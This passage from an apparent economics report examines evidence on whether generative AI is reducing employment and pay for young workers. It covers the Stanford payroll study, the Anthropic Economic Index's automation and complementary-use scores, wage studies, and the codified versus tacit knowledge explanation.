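Average pay could hide a change in individual pay, because a firm that stops recruiting young people is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at workers who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, base pay after inflation grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, but this was not specific to young workers. Young recruits' starting pay was not obviously related to exposure, while older recruits' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are all small compared with the gap in young people's employment growth.

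The Stanford study suggests two interpretations of the pay data. AI may be taking over both simple and expert tasks, with opposite effects on pay that roughly cancel out, or pay may be slow to adjust. The first would require a coincidence, because the two effects would have to be similar in size at every age. The second is more plausible for existing staff, whose salaries employers are reluctant to cut, than for new recruits. Starting pay usually responds sooner to a weak market, yet in these data young recruits in exposed jobs did no worse than others more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

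The study records only base salary, so its pay figures would not show whether a bank had also cut graduates' bonuses or a software company had cut their share awards.

Davis, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a less uniform pattern in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Across 205 occupations, AI exposure had no overall relationship with wage growth since late 2022, but the relationship varied with the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds that of entrants. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no premium and about 0.2 points higher in those with a premium near the top of the range.

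Davis concludes that AI replaces beginners while helping experienced workers. The pattern is compatible with that, but the effects are small, and the analysis uses a single wage trend for each occupation, so it cannot show whether juniors' pay fell while seniors' rose. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% and average weekly wages rose by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. This looks like what happened to the accounting clerks, but a drop in junior hiring could produce part of the wage increase without anyone getting a larger raise, because fewer juniors would be included in the average.

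The strongest evidence of falling pay comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), which compared occupations near the top and bottom of the range of AI exposure in American knowledge industries, such as finance and professional services. In government statistics, median wages in the more exposed occupations had fallen 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones by 2025, with no detectable change in employment. The relative fall by 2026 was larger in data from Revelio, a company that compiles online professional profiles and job postings, at 8.7% for advertised pay and 10.8% for starting pay.

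Household survey data also point to slower wage growth. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports that by 2026, other things being equal, wages were about 8% lower in occupations fully exposed to AI than in unexposed ones.

These results are difficult to reconcile with the Stanford payroll data, which record the salaries firms actually paid. Revelio estimates many of its starting salaries from details such as job title, location and seniority, so its figures for particular groups deserve some caution. But these estimates cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because advertised pay, which Revelio takes directly from postings, fell too. The samples also differ, since Azar and colleagues studied only knowledge industries and compared occupations within the same firm or industry.

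In their results by rank, starting pay fell by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior positions. Within junior positions, it fell at every age, including for workers over 40. The task explanation would predict this if AI took over the most skilled part of junior work, because the effect would then depend on a worker's position rather than their age. The Stanford data include age but not position, so they cannot be used to separate the two effects.

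## AI that does the task and AI that helps the worker

The managers in the German experiment were choosing between AI and a new employee. Many people instead use AI to help with work they still do themselves, which may affect employment differently. In automation, the AI system does the task, for example by writing a letter to a client from a one-line instruction. In complementary use, a person does the task with the system's help, for example by drafting the letter and asking the system whether the tone is right.

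If AI is suited to automating junior work and to helping workers with senior work, employment should fall among the young and hold steady or rise among older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test a version of this idea by comparing occupations. Because the payroll records do not identify firms, the researchers cannot see which ones use AI, so they rely on the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic analyses what people use Claude for.

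### How Claude sorts the conversations

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) describe the index's method. They compared automation with other uses in one million conversations from a week in December 2024. All came from the free and Pro versions of Claude, so the sample excludes business customers.

Claude itself sorted the conversations, first checking whether each could involve an occupational task, then matching it to one of the roughly 20,000 tasks in O*NET. The full list was too long for the model to process at once, so Claude chose among 12 broad groups of tasks, then among narrower groups, and finally among individual tasks. It also chose which of five patterns best described how the person was using the model.

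| Pattern | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Someone asks Claude to format a technical document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Someone pastes in the error message from a script, then the next error | Automation |
| Task iteration | Someone asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it | Complementary use |
| Learning | Someone asks how neural networks work | Complementary use |
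| Validation | Someone asks Claude to check a database query they have written | Complementary use |

If a conversation contained several patterns, Claude picked the most frequent one. It could also answer "none", and was instructed to do so liberally. Of the conversations it could classify, 43% were automation and 57% were complementary use. Most directive conversations involved writing, and the vast majority of feedback loops involved programming. Human raters checked 150 of the labels and agreed with about 91% of them. The conversations they checked came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, so they may not be typical.

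### From conversations to occupation scores

An occupation's automation score is the share of conversations about its tasks that Claude labelled as automation. The score for complementary use is calculated the same way. When several occupations share a task, Handa and colleagues divide its conversations equally among them. The example below shows the arithmetic for an imaginary bookkeeping job.

| Invented task | Conversations | Automation | Complementary use | Neither |
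|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing invoices | 600 | 420 | 120 | 60 |
| Explaining tax rules | 300 | 60 | 210 | 30 |
| Checking ledgers | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 510 | 370 | 120 |

This job scores 51% for automation and 37% for complementary use. The scores measure how people use Claude, not how much, so they would be the same if people had held only 100 conversations about the job in the same proportions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the amount of use separately. They use the March 2025 release of the index for their main results, and from it they give these examples of high and low scores.

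| Score | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Accountants and auditors, receptionists, office supervisors | Nursing assistants, maintenance and repair workers, marketing managers |
| Complementary use | Chief executives, registered nurses, maintenance and repair workers | Bank tellers, welders, production supervisors |

Maintenance workers are surprisingly among the highest for complementary use, though their work does not obviously involve consulting a chatbot. This is probably because householders ask Claude how to repair things. Such questions count as learning, and Claude matches them to the occupation that does the repairs. Patients' questions may raise the score for nurses in the same way. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the person asking need not work in the occupation, and they found that 23% of the conversations left after screening were unrelated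 to work.

The scores also change between releases. Office supervisors were among the highest-scoring occupations for automation in March 2025, but they are among the highest for complementary use in releases from September 2025 onwards. Customer service representatives are among the highest for automation in those later releases.

### Why the authors stopped writing "augmentation"

Anthropic calls the two kinds of use "automative" and "augmentative", and early versions of the Stanford study followed it. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write "complementary usage" instead, because "augmenting" already has a formal meaning in the economics of growth. There, a labour-augmenting technology is one that multiplies the work each person does:

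Y = F(K, A × L)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, and A is how much each worker gets done. If a new tool raises A from 1 to 1.25, 80 people can do what 100 did before. Whether the firm keeps all 100 depends on how much more it can sell. So a technology that economists call labour-augmenting can still reduce employment, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers would take the term to mean.

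AI complements workers, by contrast, if more of it makes their work more valuable to an employer. The study is meant to examine that relationship, so the new term is an improvement. But the conversations can't show that AI complements workers in this sense, because Claude's label records that someone refined a draft or asked for an explanation, not whether an employer then wanted more people like them.

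The claim has also become more cautious. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of young workers grew in the occupations where AI use was most augmentative. In the revision, they say that complementary use goes with "flat or rising" employment, especially among experienced workers.

### What the regression found

Occupations in which people use Claude heavily tend to have high automation scores, so a simple comparison could mistake a link between employment and heavy use for a link between employment and automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore put three scores into one regression: automation, complementary use and overall use. For each age group, the regression estimates how employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 varied with each score, with the other two held constant.

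The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how far occupations' scores typically lie from the average. The brackets show standard errors. The later releases are those of September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, which the authors combine.

| Age group | Automation, March 2025 | Automation, later releases | Complementary use, March 2025 | Complementary use, later releases |
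|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 (1.8) | −8.4 (1.4) | +1.6 (2.1) | −1.0 (1.9) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 (1.3) | −4.1 (1.1) | +1.0 (1.9) | −0.2 (1.5) |
| 31–34 | −1.7 (1.1) | −1.8 (0.9) | +1.4 (1.5) | −0.1 (1.3) |
| 35–40 | −1.4 (1.1) | −1.8 (0.8) | +0.4 (1.4) | −1.2 (1.0) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (1.0) | −0.8 (0.8) | +2.4 (1.0) | +2.4 (0.8) |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (0.9) | −0.4 (0.7) | +1.5 (0.8) | +1.4 (0.6) |

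Suppose two occupations have the same scores for complementary use and overall use, but one scores a standard deviation higher on automation. If employment of early-career workers grew by 2% in the occupation with the lower automation score, the first estimate implies that it fell by about 8% in the other. The difference is much smaller for workers aged 26 to 30. Above that age, the March 2025 scores show no clear effect, although the later scores suggest a small decline that reaches workers in their late thirties.

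The results for complementary use are weaker. Employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by 2.4 points more where the score was a standard deviation higher, and employment of those aged 50 and over grew by 1.5 points more. The estimate for the older group is only marginally significant with the March 2025 scores. The estimate for early-career workers changes from slightly positive to slightly negative between releases, and chance could easily produce either result. The authors also plot employment by quintile, without the regression, and describe the pattern for complementary use with the later releases as "mixed".

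The decline in employment among young workers in high-automation occupations is the well-supported part of this finding. There is some evidence that complementary use benefits older workers, but no reliable evidence that it protects young ones. However, with the March 2025 scores, employment growth among workers aged 50 and over was 3.7 points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more overall AI use. The later releases are too imprecise to confirm this.

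### The case for treating it as evidence of AI's role

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the age pattern in this regression their "most direct evidence on mechanism". Among occupations with similar overall use of Claude, employment of young workers fell more where a larger share of that use was automation. A general slump in office hiring should affect these occupations regardless of how people use Claude. In their August note, they argue that interest rates, education or remote work would not naturally produce a decline that is both linked to automation and concentrated among the young.

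This is a good argument against a slump that hit all office work equally, but it is less convincing against one that hit routine office work. Receptionists and accountants score high for automation, while nursing assistants and maintenance workers score low, and employers could have reasons unrelated to AI for wanting fewer receptionists and more nursing assistants. The regression also doesn't adjust for education, and the study's main result is considerably weaker when the authors make that adjustment.

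Employers in high-automation occupations could also have produced something close to this age pattern by cutting hiring equally at every level, because an equal cut shrinks the youngest group most. In the earlier invented example, the group in their forties shrank by a quarter as much as the young group. With a loss of 9.8 points for the young group, that ratio implies a loss of about 2.5 points for workers in their forties. The regression estimates a loss of 0.8 points for workers aged 41 to 49, but with a standard error of 1.0, that estimate is compatible with a loss of 2.5. Automation might be the reason for an equal cut, but the regression cannot show that AI is better at junior work than at senior work, because everyone in an occupation has the same automation score.

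### What the scores leave out

The index covers one company's users, who are not typical workers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of American jobs, but their tasks made up 37% of the conversations Handa and colleagues studied. The index also does not record users' ages, so it cannot show whether junior staff use Claude more for automation than their senior colleagues do.

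Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own, and its June report on the index used about 9,700 of the replies. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. This fits the idea that junior work is easier to automate, but the replies are users' own judgements, and experienced people may be more inclined to think of their work as irreplaceable.

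Low scores can also be misleading. In the lowest fifth of occupations for complementary use, the average occupation accounted for 0.01% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.33% in the highest fifth. For automation, the average rises from 0.05% in the lowest group to 0.73% in the highest. Comparing low and high scores therefore partly means comparing occupations that hardly use Claude with occupations that do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained similar results in their plots after dropping occupations with little use, which makes this objection less serious.

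An occupation's conversations divide into automation, complementary use and neither. The regression holds the share of complementary use fixed when estimating the result for automation, so more automation must mean fewer conversations that fit neither category. The estimate of −9.8 points for automation therefore does not directly compare it with complementary use. The gap between that estimate and the +1.6 points for complementary use comes closer to such a comparison, and it is large enough to suggest that the kind of use matters.

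Having fewer juniors could also be a cause of high automation rather than a result of it. The March 2025 release came out more than two years after the start of the period over which the authors measure employment. A firm that stopped recruiting juniors in 2023 for financial reasons may have left its remaining staff with more routine work, which they later handed to Claude.

Even perfectly accurate labels would not be enough to predict how employment changes, because a firm that automates a task may still win enough new business to hire more people.

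### A programmer who delegates and then reviews

Programming shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of use apart. Suppose a programmer needs code that imports customers' payment records. There are several ways to involve Claude, and under the index's definitions they would probably receive these labels:

| What the programmer does | Likely pattern | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the code, copies it into another program and spends an hour correcting it there | Directive | Automation |
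| Runs Claude's code and pastes each error message back into the chat | Feedback loop | Automation |
| Reads Claude's code in the chat and asks for changes | Task iteration | Complementary use |
| Writes the code and asks Claude to check it | Validation | Complementary use |

The programmer writes the code only in the last case. In the other three, Claude writes it and the programmer decides whether it is good enough, but the label depends on where and how the programmer checks it. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit Claude's answers outside the chat window, which would make the true share of complementary use higher than 57%.

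Debugging is even harder to classify. Someone who has written a whole script and asks for help with one error has done most of the work, but Handa and colleagues give almost exactly this example of a feedback loop, which they count as automation. Most feedback loops involve programming, so this rule probably raises the automation scores of software jobs, where employment of young workers has fallen steeply. The study's main gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, but that test uses the general exposure scores, so it does not show how much debugging contributes to the automation result.

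The more important difficulty is that the index classifies only the relationship between Claude and the person using it, which leaves out anyone the firm no longer needs to hire. Suppose the programmer is a senior engineer who used to give this kind of job to a junior colleague. The engineer now asks Claude for the code, reads it and requests changes. The index counts this as complementary use, which is correct for the engineer, but Claude has taken over a task the junior colleague used to do.

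When a senior worker gives Claude a task that would otherwise have gone to a junior, the same use may both help the senior and automate the junior's work. This would fit the age pattern well, but it would also mean that an occupation's balance between the two kinds of use is a poor guide to the risk for beginners. If such cases were common, employment of young workers should also have fallen in occupations with high scores for complementary use, but the regression shows no clear sign of that. Many of those occupations, such as nursing, may involve little work that a senior could pass to Claude instead of to a junior.

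### How the two kinds of use have shifted

People who chat with Claude have not moved steadily towards either kind of use. The share of complementary use was 57% in December 2024 and about half in the September 2025 report. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it was 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026.

Many businesses use Claude through an API, an interface that lets them build the model into their own software. Anthropic classified 77% of this use as automation in its September 2025 report. The later scores in the Stanford regression include API use, so they are a better guide to what employers do. Including it may also explain why customer service representatives joined the occupations with the highest automation scores, since automated replies to questions about payments and billing are common in the API data.

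*Learning curves*, the March 2026 report on the index, found that the automation share of API use had since fallen sharply (Anthropic, 2026). Businesses were probably not handing over less work. Coding was moving from the chat window to Claude Code, which uses the model through the API and can write and run programs with little supervision. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and the index labels each one separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in classification. If that is right, measured automation fell while programmers were delegating longer pieces of work.

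Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine its work step by step, and much less likely to delegate a task outright. So an occupation's scores may depend on how long its members have been using Claude as well as on the nature of their work.

The same work can also get a different label depending on which product people use. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary conversations, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. The index would probably count the conversation as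 complementary use and the Claude Code session as automation, even if an employer needed just as many writers in both cases.

Anthropic's examples have also made the two categories harder to tell apart. The June report's example of a feedback loop is someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The 2025 paper used a similar request, for a draft and then for changes, as its example of task iteration, which counts as complementary use. Small changes in the shares from one release to the next are therefore weak evidence of a change in how people use Claude.

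The June report contains some evidence that people stay involved when the work is more valuable. Anthropic compared conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations with those from the lowest-paid third. In the highest-paid third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic considers this closer to helping workers than to displacing them. High pay often goes with seniority, so the result is compatible with experienced staff getting more help from AI. However, the comparison is between occupations, not between junior and senior people within them.

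In Anthropic's survey, people with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding work over the next year. This may partly be because enthusiasts delegate more. It is also weak evidence about beginners' prospects, because a person can benefit from handing work to Claude even if their employer then hires fewer juniors. Respondents were more worried about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own.

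## Knowledge from books and knowledge from experience

One explanation of the age gap is that if AI supplies codified knowledge cheaply, beginners lose more of what made them worth hiring. Language models learn largely from text, which contains codified knowledge. New graduates, who have learned mostly from courses, have little else to offer an employer, whereas experienced workers also have tacit knowledge from years of practice. For example, a senior engineer who asks Claude for code still has to judge whether it will hold up when real customers use it, which engineers learn from years of seeing code fail.

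In the first version of their study, in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI replaces the "book-learning" at the core of formal education but may be less capable of replacing "the idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Brynjolfsson said in an interview for Axios' *AI is already taking jobs away from entry-level workers* that senior workers learn "tricks of the trade" that may never get written down, and that AI has not been able to learn those, "at least not yet".

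At that stage the idea was only a suggestion. In *The Canary in the Classroom*, Robbins objected that the paper measured who was affected but gave too little attention to how or why, and that it left out online learning and automated recruitment.

### Why beginners would lose more

Suppose a new graduate and an experienced colleague have the same codified knowledge but different amounts of tacit knowledge. The numbers below stand for what each is worth to an employer, in arbitrary units.

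| Invented example | New graduate | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Codified knowledge | 8 | 8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 2 | 8 |
| Total before AI | 10 | 16 |
| Total if AI supplies the codified part | 2 | 8 |

The graduate loses 80% of their value and the experienced worker loses 50%. Replacement alone therefore predicts losses at every age, with the largest among the young. But employment of workers in their late thirties and forties has grown in exposed occupations. The explanation can account for this growth only if AI also makes tacit knowledge more valuable. If the value of tacit knowledge doubled, the experienced worker's value would return to 16, while the graduate's would reach only 4. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include this effect in the 2026 revision, where they suggest that AI may complement the knowledge of senior employees as well as substitute for codified knowledge.

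The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who argued that skilled people know more than they can put into words. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) traces its use of the term to his 1966 work. On this view, practitioners learn part of their skill by doing the work, use it in a particular context, and can show it more easily than describe it. A surgeon, for example, learns to feel when the tension of tissue is wrong, and a caseworker learns which clients need closer attention.

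Some of this knowledge is also specific to a workplace. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Huckman and Pisano, who found that cardiac surgeons' performance depended partly on the organisation where they practised. Even an experienced recruit may therefore lack some of the tacit knowledge the new job requires.

### How the Stanford authors tested the idea

In a first test, included in the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, the titles and descriptions of 7,514 jobs in ADP's records. In separate requests, the model scored each job from 1 to 10 on how much it relied on codified knowledge and on how much it relied on tacit knowledge, so a job could score high or low on both.

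The instructions taught the model the distinction through examples from O*NET. These are some of them:

| O*NET category | Examples labelled codified | Examples labelled tacit |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of knowledge | Accounting, law, medicine, computers | Management, customer service, machine repair, counselling |
| Work activities | Processing information, analysing data, checking compliance with standards | Making decisions, resolving conflicts, coaching others |
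| Skills | Programming, quality control | Negotiation, persuasion, complex problem solving |

The researchers then averaged the scores of all the job titles within each occupation, without weighting the titles by how many people hold them. If an occupation has three titles with codified scores of 8, 7 and 3, its score is 6, even if nearly everyone in it has the third title. Finally, they sorted occupations into four groups, according to whether each score was above or below the average across workers in November 2022. An occupation just above the average counts as "high", the same as one far above it.

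This procedure comes from the study's appendix. The main text describes a different one, which measures codified knowledge mainly by the formal education an occupation requires, and tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. O*NET's fields of knowledge and work activities only supplement these measures. The appendix is supposed to give the details, but it does not mention education or experience requirements as part of the scores.

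The discrepancy affects how much the test can show. An index built from education requirements would necessarily overlap with education. One built from experience requirements would pick out occupations that employ experienced people anyway, so growth among older workers there would be less informative. The appendix links the published chart to the language model's scores, so the main results probably use those scores. It is less clear which index the authors used when they checked the results against education.

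Researchers in this field often use a language model as the judge, but the scores depend on which model they choose. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three models rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four characteristics, including tacit knowledge. Scores from OpenAI's o4-mini had a correlation of 0.81 with those from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.60 with those from Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores differed least on tacit knowledge, which is mildly reassuring for the Stanford test.

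Schaal also connects tacit knowledge to the difficulties of young workers, but the paper contradicts itself on wages. Tacit knowledge goes with higher wages according to the abstract, but according to the discussion it is the only one of the four characteristics that goes with lower wages. In any case, Schaal did not compare employment by age.

### What the test found

Since November 2022, employment of early-career workers has grown more slowly in occupations with high codified scores than in those with low scores. Employment of older workers has grown faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

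Both results point in the direction the explanation predicts, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the estimates "non-causal and purely suggestive". Their caution is supported by what happens when they compare occupations with a similar share of college graduates. The link between codified knowledge and slower growth among the young is no longer statistically significant, though the link between tacit knowledge and faster growth among experienced workers remains.

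The loss of statistical significance when education is held constant is hard to interpret because codified knowledge and education overlap so much. Accountants and lawyers learn their codified knowledge at university, so controlling for education removes much of the difference being studied. The lost significance does not show that codified knowledge is irrelevant, but the test cannot distinguish AI replacing book-learning from some other problem in occupations that employ graduates.

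The result that holds up is about experienced workers, but the explanation is mainly meant to account for the decline among young ones. The result may also have little to do with AI, because the four groups include all occupations, exposed or not. Machine repair, construction and counselling count as tacit-knowledge work under the instructions, and demand for such work can grow for many reasons. A better test would use only highly exposed occupations and check whether those that rely more on tacit knowledge kept their older workers while losing their younger ones.

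Like the exposure scores, these scores apply to whole occupations, so they cannot show that a 24-year-old accountant has less tacit knowledge than a 45-year-old one.

### Two awkward cases

Customer service is one of the study's leading examples of falling employment among young workers. Yet the instructions to GPT-5.4-mini classify customer service and complaint handling as tacit knowledge, on the grounds that people learn them through practice.

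These labels do not determine the occupation's final scores. The model rated each job from its description, and customer service representatives also record information and look up answers, which the instructions treat as codified. The occupation could therefore have scored high on both kinds of knowledge. Even so, the case shows a gap between the explanation and the test. The scores reflect how people acquire knowledge, while AI's ability to reproduce it depends on having a record to learn from. A representative may learn to calm an angry customer only by practising, but companies keep transcripts of such conversations, and a model can learn from thousands of them.

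Software development fits the explanation better. Under the instructions, programming counts as codified knowledge because people learn it from documentation, and employment of young developers has fallen steeply.

The other case that is hard to explain is work that does not require a degree. If AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, its effect should be weakest among people with the least formal education. But the gap between more- and less-exposed jobs also appears in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers as old as 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

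The explanation can account for this if codified knowledge includes office procedures as well as university courses. Bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks do work that is exposed to AI and often follows written rules. If ten years in such a job teach a worker little beyond those rules, experience offers little protection. On this reading, protection depends on how much there is to learn on the job after the first year or two, rather than on how long someone spent in education.

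But the evidence that experience protects these workers less is thin. Across all occupations, workers aged 26 to 30 also show a gap, though a smaller one than the youngest group, so a gap that reaches age 30 is not unusual. In an earlier version of the study, the gap for these workers extended to age 40, according to an online summary, *Brynjolfsson, Chandar & Chen — Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). If experience offered no protection in these jobs, the decline should also reach people in their forties and fifties, and the study does not report that it does.

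### What employers pay for schooling and for experience

If AI has made codified knowledge less scarce, employers should pay less for it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked for this in American wages. They treat years of schooling as a rough measure of codified knowledge and years since leaving school as a rough measure of practice. In their model, a worker's output depends on both:

Y = Q × F(E + M, T)

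Y is output, E is the codified knowledge the worker gained from schooling, M is the codified knowledge that AI supplies, and T is tacit knowledge. Q covers everything else that affects output in the occupation, such as demand, and F describes how the two kinds of knowledge combine.

The model adds E and M together because it assumes that either can replace the other. Suppose a degree raises a worker's codified knowledge from 10 units to 12. Without AI, the graduate has 20% more to work with than someone without the degree. If AI gives each of them another 10 units, both may produce more than before, but the graduate's advantage falls to 10% (22 units against 20).

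The prediction for experience also assumes that codified and tacit knowledge are complements, meaning that having more of one raises the value of the other. If so, practice becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is easy to get. The gain should be largest early in a career, when people learn fastest from practice. Later on, a loss may outweigh this gain, because some of what older workers know concerns routines that AI has made obsolete.

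Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested these predictions on 655,919 wage records from the Current Population Survey, covering January 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the quarter in the least exposed, such as truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters. The exposure scores date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. For each group, the researchers estimated how much more workers earned for each additional year of schooling or experience, and how this changed after November 2022.

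In exposed occupations, an extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay before ChatGPT and 6.9 afterwards. In the least exposed occupations, the figure was 1.7 in both periods. After adjustments, the pay advantage per year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points more in exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, with a standard error of 0.19. In an exposed occupation, someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague earned about 30 log points more before ChatGPT and about 28 more afterwards.

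The changes for experience depend on the stage of the career:

| Years since leaving school | Change in the return to one more year, in log points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | 0.10 |
| 5 | +0.23 | 0.09 |
| 15 | No clear change | – |
| 25 | −0.12 | 0.04 |

The table shows how much an additional year adds to pay, not how much pay changed. The negative figure at 25 years therefore does not mean that beginners overtook older workers. Adding up the changes year by year suggests that someone with ten years of experience gained a little over 2 log points relative to a newcomer with the same schooling, and someone with 25 years gained about as much. Newcomers' pay thus fell slightly relative to both groups, as the knowledge explanation predicts. A shift of this size is compatible with the Stanford finding that pay has changed far less than employment.

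The fall in the return to schooling holds up in several checks. It remains when the researchers exclude computer and mathematical occupations (−0.49), and no similar fall appears when they use January 2020, just before the pandemic, as the date of the change. In the survey data, the government replaces the exact pay of the highest earners, most of whom work in exposed occupations, with substitute values, and it changed its method in April 2023. Applying one cap on weekly pay throughout the period gives almost the same result, −0.53. Treating the substitute values as real wages shrinks the estimate to −0.09, but this is a poor test because every capped worker in a given month then has the same pay regardless of schooling.

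Two other checks give the result less support. When the researchers compared two groups of occupations that both have low exposure, they found a fall in the return to schooling about as large as in their main comparison. They note that the difference between those groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, which was not true of their main comparison. Still, the check shows that something other than AI can produce a fall of this size. When they replaced their exposure scores with the Stanford study's, the return to schooling still fell, by 0.42 log points, but the early-career gain from experience became much weaker. The part of the result most relevant to tacit knowledge therefore depends on how one measures exposure.

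The timing is also surprising. The largest fall mentioned in the year-by-year results, 0.91 log points, came in the first twelve months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had built AI into their work. Pay also usually adjusts slowly. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the later estimates to grow as AI improves and spreads, but they do not.

Selection may also skew the pay results. If firms have cut their hiring of beginners and now take only the best applicants, the young people left in exposed occupations are no longer typical, and their pay is a worse guide to what employers would offer the rest. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite the Stanford study as a reason to take it seriously. Their results give some support to the distinction between schooling and practice, but they concern the pay of people who have jobs, while the shortfall among young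 workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

### Whether the boundary is moving

Tacit knowledge protects experienced workers only as long as AI cannot acquire it, as Brynjolfsson's "at least not yet" suggests. Some knowledge that was tacit a few years ago may no longer be tacit.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, argues that using AI moves the boundary between knowledge from books and knowledge from experience. When a senior lawyer corrects a model's draft, or an engineer rejects an agent's plan, the system can record that judgement. Knowledge that previously existed only in someone's habits then becomes data that developers and employers can use to train or adjust the next model. Catrinescu does not measure how fast this happens and treats the rate as the least certain part of the argument.

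The supply of public codified knowledge may be shrinking. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public forum whose answers helped train the first language models. Catrinescu reports that the number had fallen to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT but accelerated afterwards, as developers asked models instead. What programmers learn from solving new problems may now remain in private conversations with models, and the companies that run those models are better placed than anyone else to use it.

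The original argument also relied on how developers trained models, which has since changed. Models still learn from text, but developers now also have them attempt tasks and reward successful attempts, which resembles practice more than reading. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. If this kind of training continues to improve, what AI can do may depend less on whether anyone has written the knowledge down and more on whether success is easy to recognise.

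Economists have not settled which kind of knowledge AI supplies. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume it supplies codified knowledge. They note, however, that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume in their model that it supplies context-specific knowledge, which is closer to tacit knowledge.

Recent figures from OpenAI show how quickly the range of tasks AI can do is widening. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its staff use AI agents, which are systems that carry out a job over many steps. In October 2026, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

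A research task of several hours usually involves some choices that no manual covers, such as which error to investigate first. Longer tasks do not necessarily require more tacit knowledge, though, since copying out a ledger can take all day. An increase this large in seven months is hard to reconcile with a fixed boundary between what AI can and cannot learn. The evidence also comes from an unusual workplace, where the staff build the tools and know how to use them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that even there, OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

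The differences in success between tasks also do not match the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge very well. OpenAI's agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. Under the Stanford instructions, both would count as codified, because that category includes programming and monitoring machines, but some programming evidently requires knowledge that is not in the documentation.

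This explanation becomes circular if anything AI learns to do is then counted as codified knowledge, because no result could count against it. Researchers can avoid this by scoring occupations first and then seeing what happens to them. The Stanford researchers scored jobs in 2026 to explain employment changes since 2022, so their test does not meet that standard. If they keep the same scores, future monthly payroll data will provide a fairer test.

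In Catrinescu's model, the age pattern could eventually reverse as more tacit knowledge becomes codified. At first, AI takes over codified tasks and firms need fewer juniors. Later, AI covers more of the tasks that once required senior judgement, and firms can give these to juniors who work with AI and cost about a third as much as seniors. Demand for juniors reaches its lowest point in 2027 in most versions of the model, and their share of the workforce then rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. These dates depend on assumptions about how fast AI spreads and how fast tacit knowledge becomes codified, so they illustrate a possibility rather than a reliable forecast.

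If AI is learning what experienced workers know, the gap between more- and less-exposed occupations should begin to appear in the payroll data for workers in their thirties and forties. By June 2026 it had not clearly appeared.

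## Whether AI makes beginners or experienced workers more productive

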